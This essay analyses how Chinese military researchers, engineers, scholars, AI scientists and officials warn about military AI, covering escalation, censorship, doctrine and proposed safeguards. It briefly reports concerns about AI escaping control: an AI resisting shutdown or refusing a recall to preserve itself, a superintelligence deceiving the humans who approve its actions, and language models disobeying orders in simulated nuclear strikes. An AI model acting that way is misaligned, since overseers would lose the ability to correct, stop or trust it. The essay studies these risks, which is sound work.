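Bresnick gives author affiliations for the 59 papers he read most closely. Of these, 20 came from the PLA or its universities and academies and 16 from companies or research organizations in the defence industry, together 61 per cent of the total. Academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the remaining 11, 8 had no information about the author's employer, 2 came from companies without clear links to the PLA or the defence industry, and 1 came from researchers at government ministries.

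The PLA's National University of Defense Technology appears 14 times among the affiliations, followed by the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering with 6. *National Defense Technology* published 9 of the papers and *Military Digest* (军事文摘) published 5. The sample therefore leans towards people who work on weapons, but a few institutions contribute a large part of it. If researchers at one university read and cite each other, their opinions are not entirely independent.

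These figures cover all 59 papers, and Bresnick does not give separate figures for those on escalation. Several of the escalation warnings he quotes in Lawfare come from PLA authors, so the concern is not limited to civilians, though the 12 papers by civilian academics could still contain most of the warnings.

An author's employer can also give them a reason to complain. A data-link laboratory belonging to the state-owned electronics company CETC appears five times in the list, and poor data links are among the problems Bresnick's authors describe. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance writes that Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones and that the government should fund companies to improve them. He may be right, but he is also requesting money for his members. Warnings about escalation are harder to explain this way. A laboratory that tests weapons might benefit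 if officials took these warnings seriously, but most weapons developers would face delays.

### What open sources cannot show

Chinese journals operate under state censorship. Bresnick notes that censors could remove entire publications from the database, and that experts may find it harder to disagree with the Party as the political system tightens. Some authors will censor their own doubts or not write about them at all, so a count of published articles will miss some concerns.

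Censorship could make published warnings an unreliable guide to what worries Chinese experts. An author who wrote that a particular Chinese missile might start a war by mistake would be criticizing the PLA and could suffer professionally, whereas writing that American AI threatens stability would be much less risky. This may be one reason the Chinese work in the European Leadership Network bibliography concentrates on other countries. Readers of open journals may therefore underestimate how much Chinese experts worry about their own side's weapons and overestimate how much of the danger those experts think comes from abroad.

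Bresnick tries to allow for this caution by treating recommendations as indirect criticism. If an author says China should develop better tests for autonomous weapons, Bresnick takes it as a sign that existing tests are inadequate. That is often a fair reading, especially where open criticism is risky. But engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work, so this method could make authors seem more dissatisfied than they are.

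CNKI also omits secret work, so it would not include, for example, a report by PLA staff alarmed by a simulated clash between autonomous boats. Bresnick notes that even authors with PLA ties may not know about the military's latest systems or may not have permission to write about them. The people who know the most may therefore publish the least in open journals, and they could be more worried or more confident than those who do publish.

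Bresnick warns that the CNKI database may not include all articles from newer or more specialized journals. Searches for general terms also tend to find enthusiasts. *The US Factor* acknowledges that people who discuss military AI typically believe in its potential, since a strategist who thinks AI will matter little has less reason to write about it. Searches may miss writers who worry about crises but think little about technology, because they may write about naval encounters or hotlines without using the word "intelligent".

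Keyword searches would not reliably show how common these warnings are. A search for *shikong* ("loss of control") would miss papers that describe an accidental war between two fleets but don't use the term, and it would return engineering papers about drones losing control in strong wind. A search for "control" (控制) would also return every article on command and control (指挥控制), a routine subject in military writing.

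Some of the warnings may also have come from abroad. *The US Factor* found that Chinese authors closely follow American ideas and even terminology, and the phrase "flash war" may have come from Europe. If ten Chinese authors repeat a warning from one American report, a researcher will count ten warnings that all come from one argument. The ten authors presumably found it convincing, but their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate analyses would be.

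None of these studies measures whether the warnings influence the PLA. Bresnick explicitly makes no claim about his authors' influence on the armed forces or the defence establishment. The closest evidence is the Lancaster study's report that the AlphaGo article was the most cited and downloaded of its 140. Engineers working on command software would have good reason to cite that article. Its citations show that other researchers find it useful, but not whether the officers who write the rules for opening fire have read it.

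## Which Chinese experts issue the warnings?

In a 2017 article in the journal *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), Wang Li of the state-owned electronics company CETC urged China to catch up with American military AI. "Being backward means being under the control of others," Wang wrote, as translated in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题*, published in the same journal in 2024 by He Jie 何杰, Sun Xiaoyu 孙啸宇 and two colleagues, counts disasters caused by out-of-control AI among the main ethical problems of military AI. All four work for Dalian Medical University or its hospital, two of them in the student affairs office.

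The worry has clearly spread to non-specialists, but they are unlikely to know how a missile's software fails or how a naval headquarters runs a crisis. The more specific warnings come from people who work more closely with the weapons, the diplomacy or the AI.

### Researchers in the armed forces

Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, co-author of the much-cited AlphaGo article, is better known for urging speed than caution. He has since turned to more capable AI, and in January 2025 he and Rong discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and war in a *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Two months earlier, an American congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

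Liao Wei 廖伟, Wang Xiangyu 王翔宇 and Li Hongwei 李宏伟 (2024) want strict control over any military use of "strong" AI because of the "singularity", so that it doesn't lead to a situation that is bad for humans. They seem to mean the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, not the battlefield "singularity" of combat too fast for people to follow. They class all present AI as "weak" and say that military research on it must go ahead now. Liao belongs to a PLA unit in Korla, Wang to the Xinjiang Military Region and Li to the Army Engineering University in Nanjing. Their paper, *人工智能在军事领域的应用综述*, surveys how armed forces use AI to advise commanders, train troops, control uncrewed vehicles and recognize targets.

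This position requires no change to any current programme. An officer developing target-recognition software can accept it completely, because the software counts as weak AI. But weak AI can still mislabel a trawler as a warship and start a clash.

Other military researchers worry about current systems. Some at the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA Air Force expect AI to make crises uncontrollable. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who also warn of automation bias, link such crises to machine faults. Bresnick cites their 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs Review* for the points that AI-enabled weapons are unreliable and that losing control of them could cause escalation. Bresnick also mentions an article on cyberattacks by PLA-affiliated researchers in the same journal. The two are probably the same article, in which case Zhang and Du are military researchers who chose a journal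 for diplomats and academics.

Articles for soldiers are more practical. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). Takagi reports that the writers expect AI to bring significant advantages but acknowledge malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas and enemy manipulation.

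Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discussed AI's limits in the newspaper *People's Navy*. The article was part of a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligentized warfare and Xi Jinping's call for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Caution can support such a campaign, because sailors who know what the software cannot do are less likely to approve a bad shot and will be better at using it.

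### Engineers

Experts who write technical articles, many of whom work in the defence industry, mostly write about parts of weapons. Among those Bresnick cites, Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou study how to test whether a missile's homing sensor can resist jamming, and complain that the results of machine learning are hard to explain. Jiang Guangshun, Wang Fang and Ren Yunlong, who write about air and missile defence, think AI's greatest weakness is that its software and hardware are vulnerable to attack.

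Engineers and security scholars can ask different questions about the same fault. Suppose jamming cuts the share of targets that a missile identifies correctly from 95 to 80 per cent. An engineer will want to recover the 15 points, while a security scholar will ask what the other 20 missiles in every hundred hit, and whether it belonged to a country that will retaliate.

A list of faults can also become an argument for investment. Fang Chao 房超, Li Zhengfeng 李正风 and colleagues (2020), in *基于比较分析的人工智能技术创新路径研究*, wrote that AI needed to become more flexible, explainable, robust and safe. After comparing its development with that of nuclear energy and solar power, they recommended three steps:

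1. Apply civilian research directly to military use.
2. Have civilian and military developers innovate together.
3. Let military demand drive civilian demand.

They also wanted more funding, along with research on ethics. Fang and one of the co-authors, Xue Ying, wrote the 2021 article from Tsinghua's Laboratory for High Technology that described China's military AI as "still in its infancy". They knew the weaknesses well and proposed to fix them by developing the technology further.

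### Scholars of international security

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which publishes the AI glossaries, is the institution with the most foreign contacts. The university founded it in November 2018. Its researchers carry out projects for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. They also hold Track II talks with American and European experts and work with the UN's disarmament research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

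In June 2026 the centre published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays in English by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. AI-enabled cyber incidents are Xiao's main example.

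Dong Ting, a fellow at the centre, describes how a fake video could cause a crisis without any weapon malfunctioning. The video takes minutes to make, but experts need days or weeks to establish whether it is real. The public is angry within hours, and diplomats protest before the experts have finished. In the meantime, governments that distrust each other assume the worst. Dong writes that AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction".

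A third essayist, the CISS fellow Sun Chenghao, lists loss of control over advanced AI under "non-military domains", together with biosecurity and the false statements that language models produce. On military matters, he writes mainly about nuclear weapons. Sun therefore treats loss of control over AI and nuclear crises as separate problems, unlike many writers on *shikong*.

Scholars at the same school can reach different conclusions about military AI. Qi Haotian, deputy head of security studies at Peking University's School of International Studies, fears that opposing systems could start a self-reinforcing escalation. Wang Dong was an associate professor at the same school when he and Jia Zifang, a lecturer at China Foreign Affairs University, argued that AI does not affect nuclear stability.

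Some of the experts work in Shanghai. Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute, and his co-author Ding Yi works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. They warn that American AI makes nuclear war more likely, and they advise China to greatly improve its own intelligentized forces, promote global rules and look for common ground with Washington. Their article appeared in *Global Review* (国际展望), the journal of a state think tank, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. In 2022 the same journal published an article by Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, whom Bresnick cites as fearing that terrorists will acquire AI-enabled weapons.

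Other warnings come from regional specialists and concern the armed forces of the regions they study. Wu Qiong, a lecturer in the School of Arabic at Ningxia University, expects Russian military AI to increase the risk of accidental war with NATO. Wu's article has little on whether Chinese weapons could cause the same kind of accident.

Retired officers and diplomats contribute mainly outside academic journals. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the Tsinghua centre's founding chair, and Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, has been a senior fellow there. In 2020 Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, publicly urged their two countries to work together to reduce the risks of AI. Sun counts retired officers among the people who can sustain unofficial talks on crisis decisions. They know how a headquarters behaves under pressure, and can probably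 speak more freely than serving officers. Counts of journal articles do not include what they say in closed meetings.

### AI scientists

Zeng Yi is the Chinese AI scientist who has spoken most prominently about weapons. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he directs a centre on AI ethics and governance. On 18 July 2023, he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on the risks of AI. The Council's official record, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), shows that it invited him as an outside expert under rule 39. The other outside expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

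Zeng was therefore speaking as a scientist, not for the Chinese government. Britain chaired the meeting, and according to the South China Morning Post he also co-directed a joint Chinese-British research centre. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published his text the next day, which suggests the authorities had no objection.

Zeng (2023) argued in *AI for the good of international peace and security* that present AI systems process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them to make decisions as a responsible person would. He found it misleading that chatbots say "I think", since there is no "I" in them. He concluded that AI should never directly make a decision that leads to the destruction of human life.

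He wanted every AI-enabled weapon to be under "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control. He said control would fail this test if, for example, operators had too much to take in.

Zeng also wanted to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, because somebody would very probably misuse them. He said that countries should use AI to defend computer networks, not attack them, and to detect disinformation and misunderstandings between countries. He also said that governments should not let AI negotiate with other countries on its own, which could be "catastrophic for mankind". This matters in a crisis, when two governments might be tempted to let software draft and answer messages at machine speed.

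Zeng said that humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. He told the Council that a boy had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the earth from an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea very risky and perhaps scientifically unsound, but much better than countries using AI to attack each other with nuclear weapons. He did not discuss how a nuclear crisis might begin, or mention the strategists' main subjects of false alarms, exposed missile launchers and shared command systems.

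He did talk about extinction, and gave two reasons to fear it. In the short term, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) a practical reason to protect humankind. In another statement from 2023, he compared how a superintelligence might see humans to how humans see ants.

Zeng fears that today's AI systems understand too little, and that a superintelligence might understand a great deal and not care. Requiring human approval of every shot would help with the first problem but do less about the second, because a superintelligence might be able to persuade or deceive the person giving approval.

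Fang Binxing is a network security expert who directs a national engineering laboratory at Guangzhou University. Many Chinese internet users know him for helping to build the "Great Firewall", the country's internet censorship system. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a 2020 text in which he imagined AI systems that evolve until they need to defend their "right to survive". If they were willing to harm people to protect themselves, he wrote, they would become autonomous systems able to fight humans, with disastrous results.

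Fang describes a system defending its own survival, not a malfunction. A drone doing this would receive a recall order and refuse it, perhaps because returning to base meant being switched off. A better radio would not solve that problem, though it would help a drone that missed the order because its radio was broken. Fang's statement is conditional, and he does not limit it to weapons.

Several other leading scientists have given general warnings about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best if humanity had never discovered uranium and radium. Ya-Qin Zhang, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy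 of AI signed a joint statement with Western colleagues warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks". In 2024, participants in the same series of meetings recalled how scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe.

These general statements mention nuclear weapons mostly as a comparison, to show how serious the danger from AI is. Su Ruolin 苏若林 and Jia Kai 贾开 (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that the comparison is a trap because it leads people to overlook how differently the two technologies work and affect the world. They say it also encourages people to see AI as a second Cold War between two countries and to forget everyone else. For instance, an agreement between Beijing and Washington modelled on nuclear arms control would not bind a drone manufacturer in a third country.

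Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some prominent Chinese scientists hold such views, but not how many. Their quotations rarely mention weapons, but this is not evidence that scientists ignore the subject, because Wasil and Durgin left military uses of AI for later research.

In 2025, AI researchers with ties to Tsinghua brought the two subjects together by letting language models order simulated nuclear strikes. The disobedience they measured is a small-scale version of what Fang feared, though their warning is based on knowledge of the models rather than of military command.

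### Caution because AI is overrated

Li Hao and Du Yanbo urge caution because they expect less of the technology. Their 2022 article in *Military Digest* warned against reforming the PLA around vague ideas of AI. According to *The US Factor*, they argued that such reforms would harm a modernization already under way, and that AI could then prove "counterproductive" to the change it was supposed to bring about.

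For example, a headquarters might dismiss half its planning staff because it expects software to replace them. If the software performs worse than expected, the headquarters will lack the staff to make up for it and will plan worse than before, even though there has been no explosion or strike on a foreign ship.

Better AI would weaken this objection, since the software might then do what the enthusiasts promised. But it could strengthen the fear of escalation, because commanders would have more reason to let good software act quickly and on its own. AI has improved greatly since 2022, so Li and Du's doubts about the technology may be out of date, but their warning about reforming an army around a forecast still applies.

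The two kinds of caution can lead to the same policy for a while. If the PLA followed Li and Du's advice, it would field fewer immature systems and probably have fewer accidents, although the passages quoted in *The US Factor* are about failed reform, not war. Ma Zhixuan's call for caution, which Bresnick links to safety worries, appeared in the same magazine a year earlier.

### How posts and readers may shape the warnings

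The last column of this table is inference. None of these authors says that their position affects what they write.

| Group | What they stress | Main readers | Possible effect of their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA researchers | Crises that nobody can control; faults that troops should know about | Other officers, soldiers, defence scholars | It is safer to criticize future or foreign AI than the PLA's own weapons |
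| Engineers | Faults in particular systems | Other engineers, funders of research | A fault can justify the next project |
| Civilian security scholars | Misjudgement and nuclear stability | Academics, ministries, foreign experts | They have reason to write about rivals and to offer proposals that diplomats can use |
| AI scientists | AI that escapes human oversight | Other scientists, international bodies | They know the models better than the weapons |

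Some authors don't fit these tendencies. Liao and his co-authors serve in the armed forces but warn about strong AI, as a scientist might. Zhang and Du connect technical faults to escalation.

Public money supports much of the civilian work. A Shanghai government programme paid for Ding and Jiang's research as part of a project on AI in American nuclear forces. China's National Social Science Fund supported Wu's article on Russia, Su and Jia's on the nuclear comparison, and Zhu Rongsheng's work at Tsinghua CISS on AI and international security. These grants suggest that it is acceptable for Chinese scholars to warn about the military use of AI, at least when the weapons are foreign or the danger is shared. They do not show that the government agrees with the scholars.

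Experts' recommendations may also vary with the language they write in. Ding and Jiang, writing in Chinese, recommend that China strengthen its forces. Xiao, writing in English before a visit to China by President Trump, asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI. Both recommendations could be sincere, and they could differ simply because they come from different people.

Qi, at least, made the same main argument to English-language and Chinese readers. His 2026 English essay describes the risks of military AI as common to both countries. *超越二元论* (2025), which he wrote for Chinese academics, also rejects a simple choice between competition and cooperation.

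## Do Chinese officials and military doctrine share the concern?

Chinese officials also warn publicly about military AI, but mostly about how a reckless government might use it. The experts worry more about accidents, which could happen even to a careful government.

### What officials have said

On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang objected to militarizing AI without restriction, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence war decisions too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these practices could make the technology run out of control and even bring about the disaster shown in the American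 film *The Terminator*.

A navy can choose to avoid all four practices, but a sensor error could still cause one of its patrol boats to leave its patrol line.

The English version of Jiang's answer also makes a more specific promise about weapons than the Chinese version does. The English says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) repeats this for foreign readers. The Chinese states only the broader principle that humans should direct military uses of AI. A translator may simply have added the line about weapons, which Chinese diplomats often use.

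China had already made Jiang's complaint about countries that seek absolute military dominance before the events he was asked about. In December 2021, Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on military AI at a review conference in Geneva of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The South China Morning Post reported that Li said China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. According to the position paper, regulating military AI would build trust, maintain strategic stability, prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns.

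China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a text in October 2025 that lists the same four benefits in nearly the same words. The government's arms-control white paper, published a month later, places AI alongside outer space and cyberspace as a new field that needs international rules. AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2025, so wording this stable probably reflects a settled diplomatic position rather than a fresh assessment of the danger.

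That position does not oppose military AI itself. Shen Jian, the current disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He asked for prudence and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li Chijiang, an arms-control official, made a similar appeal at a summit whose declaration China did not join, urging all countries to abandon their obsession with absolute military advantage.

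Xi Jinping's best-known statement on the subject is about AI in general. He made it in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026). According to the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The summary does not mention weapons or armed forces.

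In DigiChina's collection of analyst comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's speech also used the word *shikong* (loss of control). It was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI, though she finds it unclear how much he had in mind. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, so officers will take the principle seriously, but it doesn't specify whether a patrol boat may open fire without human approval.

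Officials spoke more directly about military AI in September 2026, when Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to approach it cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. This comes from a single sentence in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). "Miscalculation" is closer to the experts' fears than "absolute military superiority" is, because a government can miscalculate without wanting to dominate anyone.

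On 16 September, Defence Minister Dong Jun opened the Xiangshan Forum, which brings foreign military delegations to Beijing. He warned of the militarization and misuse of emerging technologies and asked countries to hold security talks on AI, outer space and the deep sea (CNA, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*). He also wanted countries to assess risks and share their experience (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*). Unlike Jiang, Dong did not directly mention the United States (ABC Color, Paraguay, *El ministro chino de Defensa pide "prepararse antes de que llueva"*, 2026).

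The Defence Ministry's own release on the speech doesn't mention AI and says only that the PLA wants to strengthen security governance in "emerging domains" (新兴领域). The release is a few paragraphs long and leaves out a great deal, so the omission doesn't mean much. But the ministry's announcement of the forum programme lists the risks and control of military uses of emerging technology as one of eight parallel sessions.

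The official remark closest to the experts' warnings is from Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN. On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that AI and unmanned systems could be powerful tools for peace but could also become "drivers of conflict escalation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He did not explain how they could escalate a conflict. He went on to object to "technological barriers" and to countries that overstretch the idea of national security, which Xi had also criticized in July. Chinese officials use these phrases to complain about American limits on technology exports.

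None of these statements suggests that a Chinese weapon might start a fight by mistake, or that China should behave differently in a crisis.

### War situation control

PLA doctrine is a stricter test of official concern, since it guides how commanders act. Bresnick writes in Lawfare that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an official text that guides military thinking, gives a prominent place to war situation control. This is the belief that leaders can manage a conflict's scale, pace and outcome. Chinese strategists appear optimistic that planning and technology will let them steer "informationized local wars", meaning limited regional wars between forces connected by modern networks.

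A second belief is that leaders who can control a crisis can also use it. Chinese military theory includes the idea of "seiz[ing] opportunities" that crises create, and according to official guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political goals. Bresnick writes that in an escalating situation, those goals appear to matter more than minimizing the risk of a clash.

He sees the same confidence in how China behaves. Its forces make risky manoeuvres close to American ones, and senior American officials think the aim is to make the United States change lawful operations. Beijing cut military communication channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The following year it did not take the American defence secretary's calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Refusing to talk can put pressure on the other side,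 but it is only safe if nothing serious happens in the meantime.

Suppose a Chinese commander wants another country's ships to leave a disputed reef. He sends two patrol boats, waits a day to see what the other side does, and then decides whether to send four, keep two or withdraw. For this to work, his boats must do exactly what he ordered, the other side must understand that the move is limited, and he must have accurate information and enough time to choose the next step.

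The experts' warnings cast doubt on each of these conditions. An autonomous boat may fire when the commander wanted it only to block. The other captain can't tell whether a person ordered the boat to approach. The commander's picture of the situation may come from software that nobody can explain. Two automated systems may exchange several rounds of fire before he makes a decision. Bresnick concludes that these experts appear to disagree with existing Chinese crisis theory, most of which dates from before AI became important.

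The warnings threaten the second belief even more than the first, because a small rise in the chance of losing control can make a useful crisis not worth starting. In this invented example, China gains 10 points from a crisis that stays under control and loses 100 from one that doesn't. If leaders think the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, starting the crisis is worth 4.5 points on average. If AI raises the chance to 15 per cent, the average falls to minus 6.5. The break-even point is about 9 per cent, so starting crises could be a mistake even if leaders kept most of them under control.

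Past success doesn't help much to distinguish these cases. If each crisis had a 5 per cent chance of getting out of control, ten in a row would end safely about 60 per cent of the time. With a 15 per cent chance, they would do so about 20 per cent of the time. In any case, nearly all of the PLA's experience comes from encounters between human crews.

Chinese theorists are less confident about nuclear escalation. Bresnick reports that they doubt Beijing could control it, and that their views on war situation control in general have become more cautious in recent years. On nuclear war, then, doctrine partly matches the experts' warnings. But confidence about controlling conventional crises is justified only if those crises don't turn nuclear, and many of the experts fear that AI will make such escalation more likely.

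AI might help commanders control a slow crisis in which only one side relies on it. Better sensors and faster analysis would give them a clearer view of the situation, and Pang Hongliang of the PLA's National Defense University expected robots to make limited wars easier to keep limited. This argument for the doctrine is less persuasive when both sides rely on AI, because better information about where the enemy's boats are doesn't tell a commander what the boats' software will do next.

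### Has the doctrine changed?

In September 2024, Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to military crises or its official guidance on them. The articles he had read are not official guidance, so the PLA is not obliged to respond to them. The two official texts he cites are seven years apart. If the PLA revises such texts that rarely, its not having done so by 2024 is weak evidence that its leaders had considered and rejected the warnings.

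Intelligentized war still has no official definition, so it is also unclear what kind of war the doctrine would have to control. Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, a Japanese article from October 2026, presents a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, as representative. Li describes an integrated war fought with intelligentized weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in the electromagnetic and cyber domains and in people's minds. His definition covers where such a war takes place and what forces fight with, but not how leaders would keep it limited.

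A more recent article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, does link faults to escalation, as the experts do. In *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, published on 15 September 2026, Xie Siqiang 谢思强 of the PLA's Academy of Military Science writes that biased data may magnify strategic misjudgement and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Unlike Jiang, he doesn't attribute the danger to any particular country.

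Xie spends one sentence on this before turning to China's proposals for governing AI, the views of foreign guests at earlier Xiangshan Forums and the need for rules under the UN. He doesn't mention war situation control or say what a Chinese commander should do differently. A newspaper commentary also isn't doctrine. This one shows that the PLA lets its soldiers read that AI could escalate a conflict, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction with doctrine.

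Xie ends the article by saying that each frank exchange reduces the risk of misjudgement. This is hard to reconcile with leaving an American defence secretary's call unanswered, though Xie doesn't make the comparison.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Chinese warnings can be read as an attempt to restrain rivals. A country that thinks it is behind has an interest in rules against "absolute military superiority", because they restrict the leader more. Several official statements fit this reading well. Jiang was criticizing the United States, and the clause about weapons appears only in the English version of his answer. Dong was speaking to foreign delegations, and Fu and Sun were addressing the UN.

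State media can use experts in the same way. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), an English-language *China Daily* article, quotes experts who warn that rushing AI into lethal weapons could start an arms race and make conflict more likely. The article is about the Pentagon's dispute with the American company Anthropic. Fudan University's development institute reposted it on the day Jiang gave his answer.

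The other reading is that the experts mean what they say. An article in a Chinese defence journal is a poor way to influence Washington, because few Americans will see it. Authors who list the PLA's shortages of combat data and its weak testing also reveal weaknesses that a propagandist would prefer to leave out. Foreign researchers do search these journals, as Bresnick did, and Chinese authors presumably know that, but someone who wanted to be heard abroad would publish in English.

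Ding and Jiang's Chinese article is a good test of whether such warnings are sincere, because it follows its warning about American AI with advice to strengthen China's own forces. If the purpose was to talk Americans out of building AI weapons, that advice was a mistake, since it would give an American general a reason to build faster. The advice makes more sense if it was meant for Chinese readers and came from people who believe the danger is real.

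Jiang Tianjiao, one of the two authors, has also written for readers in both countries. Interia's *AI stwarza ryzyko zagłady nuklearnej*, a Polish report, summarizes proposals by him and Melanie Sisson of Brookings before Xi's September 2026 meeting with Trump. According to the report, Jiang wanted several measures, including red lines to stop machines from deciding on their own to use weapons of mass destruction. The summary doesn't mention a Chinese build-up. In his Chinese article, Jiang also calls for global rules and common ground with Washington, so he has emphasized different parts of the same position for each audience.

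The first reading explains much of what officials say at press conferences, and the second explains most of what specialists write to each other. Xie's commentary falls between the two, because it was written in Chinese for a soldiers' newspaper but appeared as foreign delegations were arriving for the forum it describes.

An official can believe a warning and also use it against a rival. If Chinese warnings were meant only to hold back the leading country, they should fade as China catches up. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes the opposite trend in civilian AI in her contribution to the DigiChina collection. Chinese decision makers, she writes, treated the safety of large models as a distant concern when their own models lagged, and pay more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether this is strategic or opportunistic, because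 China also wants to be a credible leader on AI governance.

Statements alone, whether in Chinese or English, can't settle whether China's concern is sincere. Better evidence would be China giving up an advantage, such as by keeping military phone lines open when it would rather show anger, or by announcing that a specific Chinese weapon will never fire without human approval.

### Can someone fear these weapons and still want them?

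The experts Bresnick studied usually favour building the systems they warn about, and officials take much the same position. According to Interia, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that AI has gone from a battlefield aid to one of the factors that decide how a clash goes. Supporting these systems while warning about them can look like hypocrisy, or like evidence that the fear is for show.

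A simple example shows why it needn't be either. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to field autonomous weapons, and each fears both an accidental war and defeat by the other. The table shows the sum of one country's chances of these two outcomes, using invented figures.

| | Rival holds back | Rival fields the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 2% accident + 5% defeat = 7% | 4% accident + 20% defeat = 24% |
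| This country fields the weapons | 4% accident + 2% defeat = 6% | 8% accident + 5% defeat = 13% |

Whatever the rival does, this country is safer if it fields the weapons. Its risk is 6 per cent instead of 7 if the rival holds back, and 13 per cent instead of 24 if the rival fields them. But if both countries follow this reasoning, each faces a 13 per cent risk instead of the 7 per cent it would face if both held back. An honest adviser could therefore warn that the weapons make accidental war more likely, recommend building them, and ask for an agreement that both sides hold back. Ding and Jiang's advice is close to this, and Interia describes both governments as worried that one-sided limits would give the rival an advantage.

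The argument depends on the numbers. If fielding the weapons on both sides raised the chance of accidental war to 25 per cent, the bottom right cell would be 30 per cent, and holding back would be safer even if the rival went ahead. An author who expects AI to make crises uncontrollable therefore needs to explain why defeat would still be the greater risk. Bresnick doesn't report any author who compares the two risks.

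Military AI also has different uses, so a country that fears falling behind could start with software that finds mines or schedules repairs and hold off on boats that choose their own targets. Someone can consistently support AI in general and want to delay weapons like these boats.

A strategist can consistently believe that AI makes crises hard to control and that China must have AI weapons anyway. But the first belief contradicts the doctrine that China will be able to raise the pressure in a crisis, stop when it likes and come out ahead, at least when both sides have those weapons. The PLA could resolve the contradiction by fielding the weapons for a war it can't avoid and keeping them out of the patrols and close approaches it uses to put pressure on its neighbours.

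## What safeguards do Chinese experts propose, and which have been adopted?

China could agree with the United States to keep autonomous weapons out of routine patrols, instead of deciding this alone. Colin Kahl, a former American under secretary of defence, suggests a joint rule in the piece that Sisson wrote with members of both Track II delegations. Both countries would promise that a human must authorize any use of weapons when their ships shadow each other or their aircraft intercept each other in peacetime. Chinese experts propose a wider range of safeguards, and the two governments have taken steps towards some of them.

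| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Chinese proponents | Closest official step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for the use of force | A weapon attacks the wrong target | Zeng Yi, Sun Chenghao | Reported Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | A machine's error leads to a nuclear launch | Zeng, Sun | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 |
| Testing before deployment | Faults stay hidden until a crisis | Qi Haotian and several authors in Bresnick's sample | Planned exchange on testing advanced models |
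| Crisis hotline | Leaders mistake a fault for an attack | Qi, Xiao Qian | AI-incident channel, announced September 2026 |
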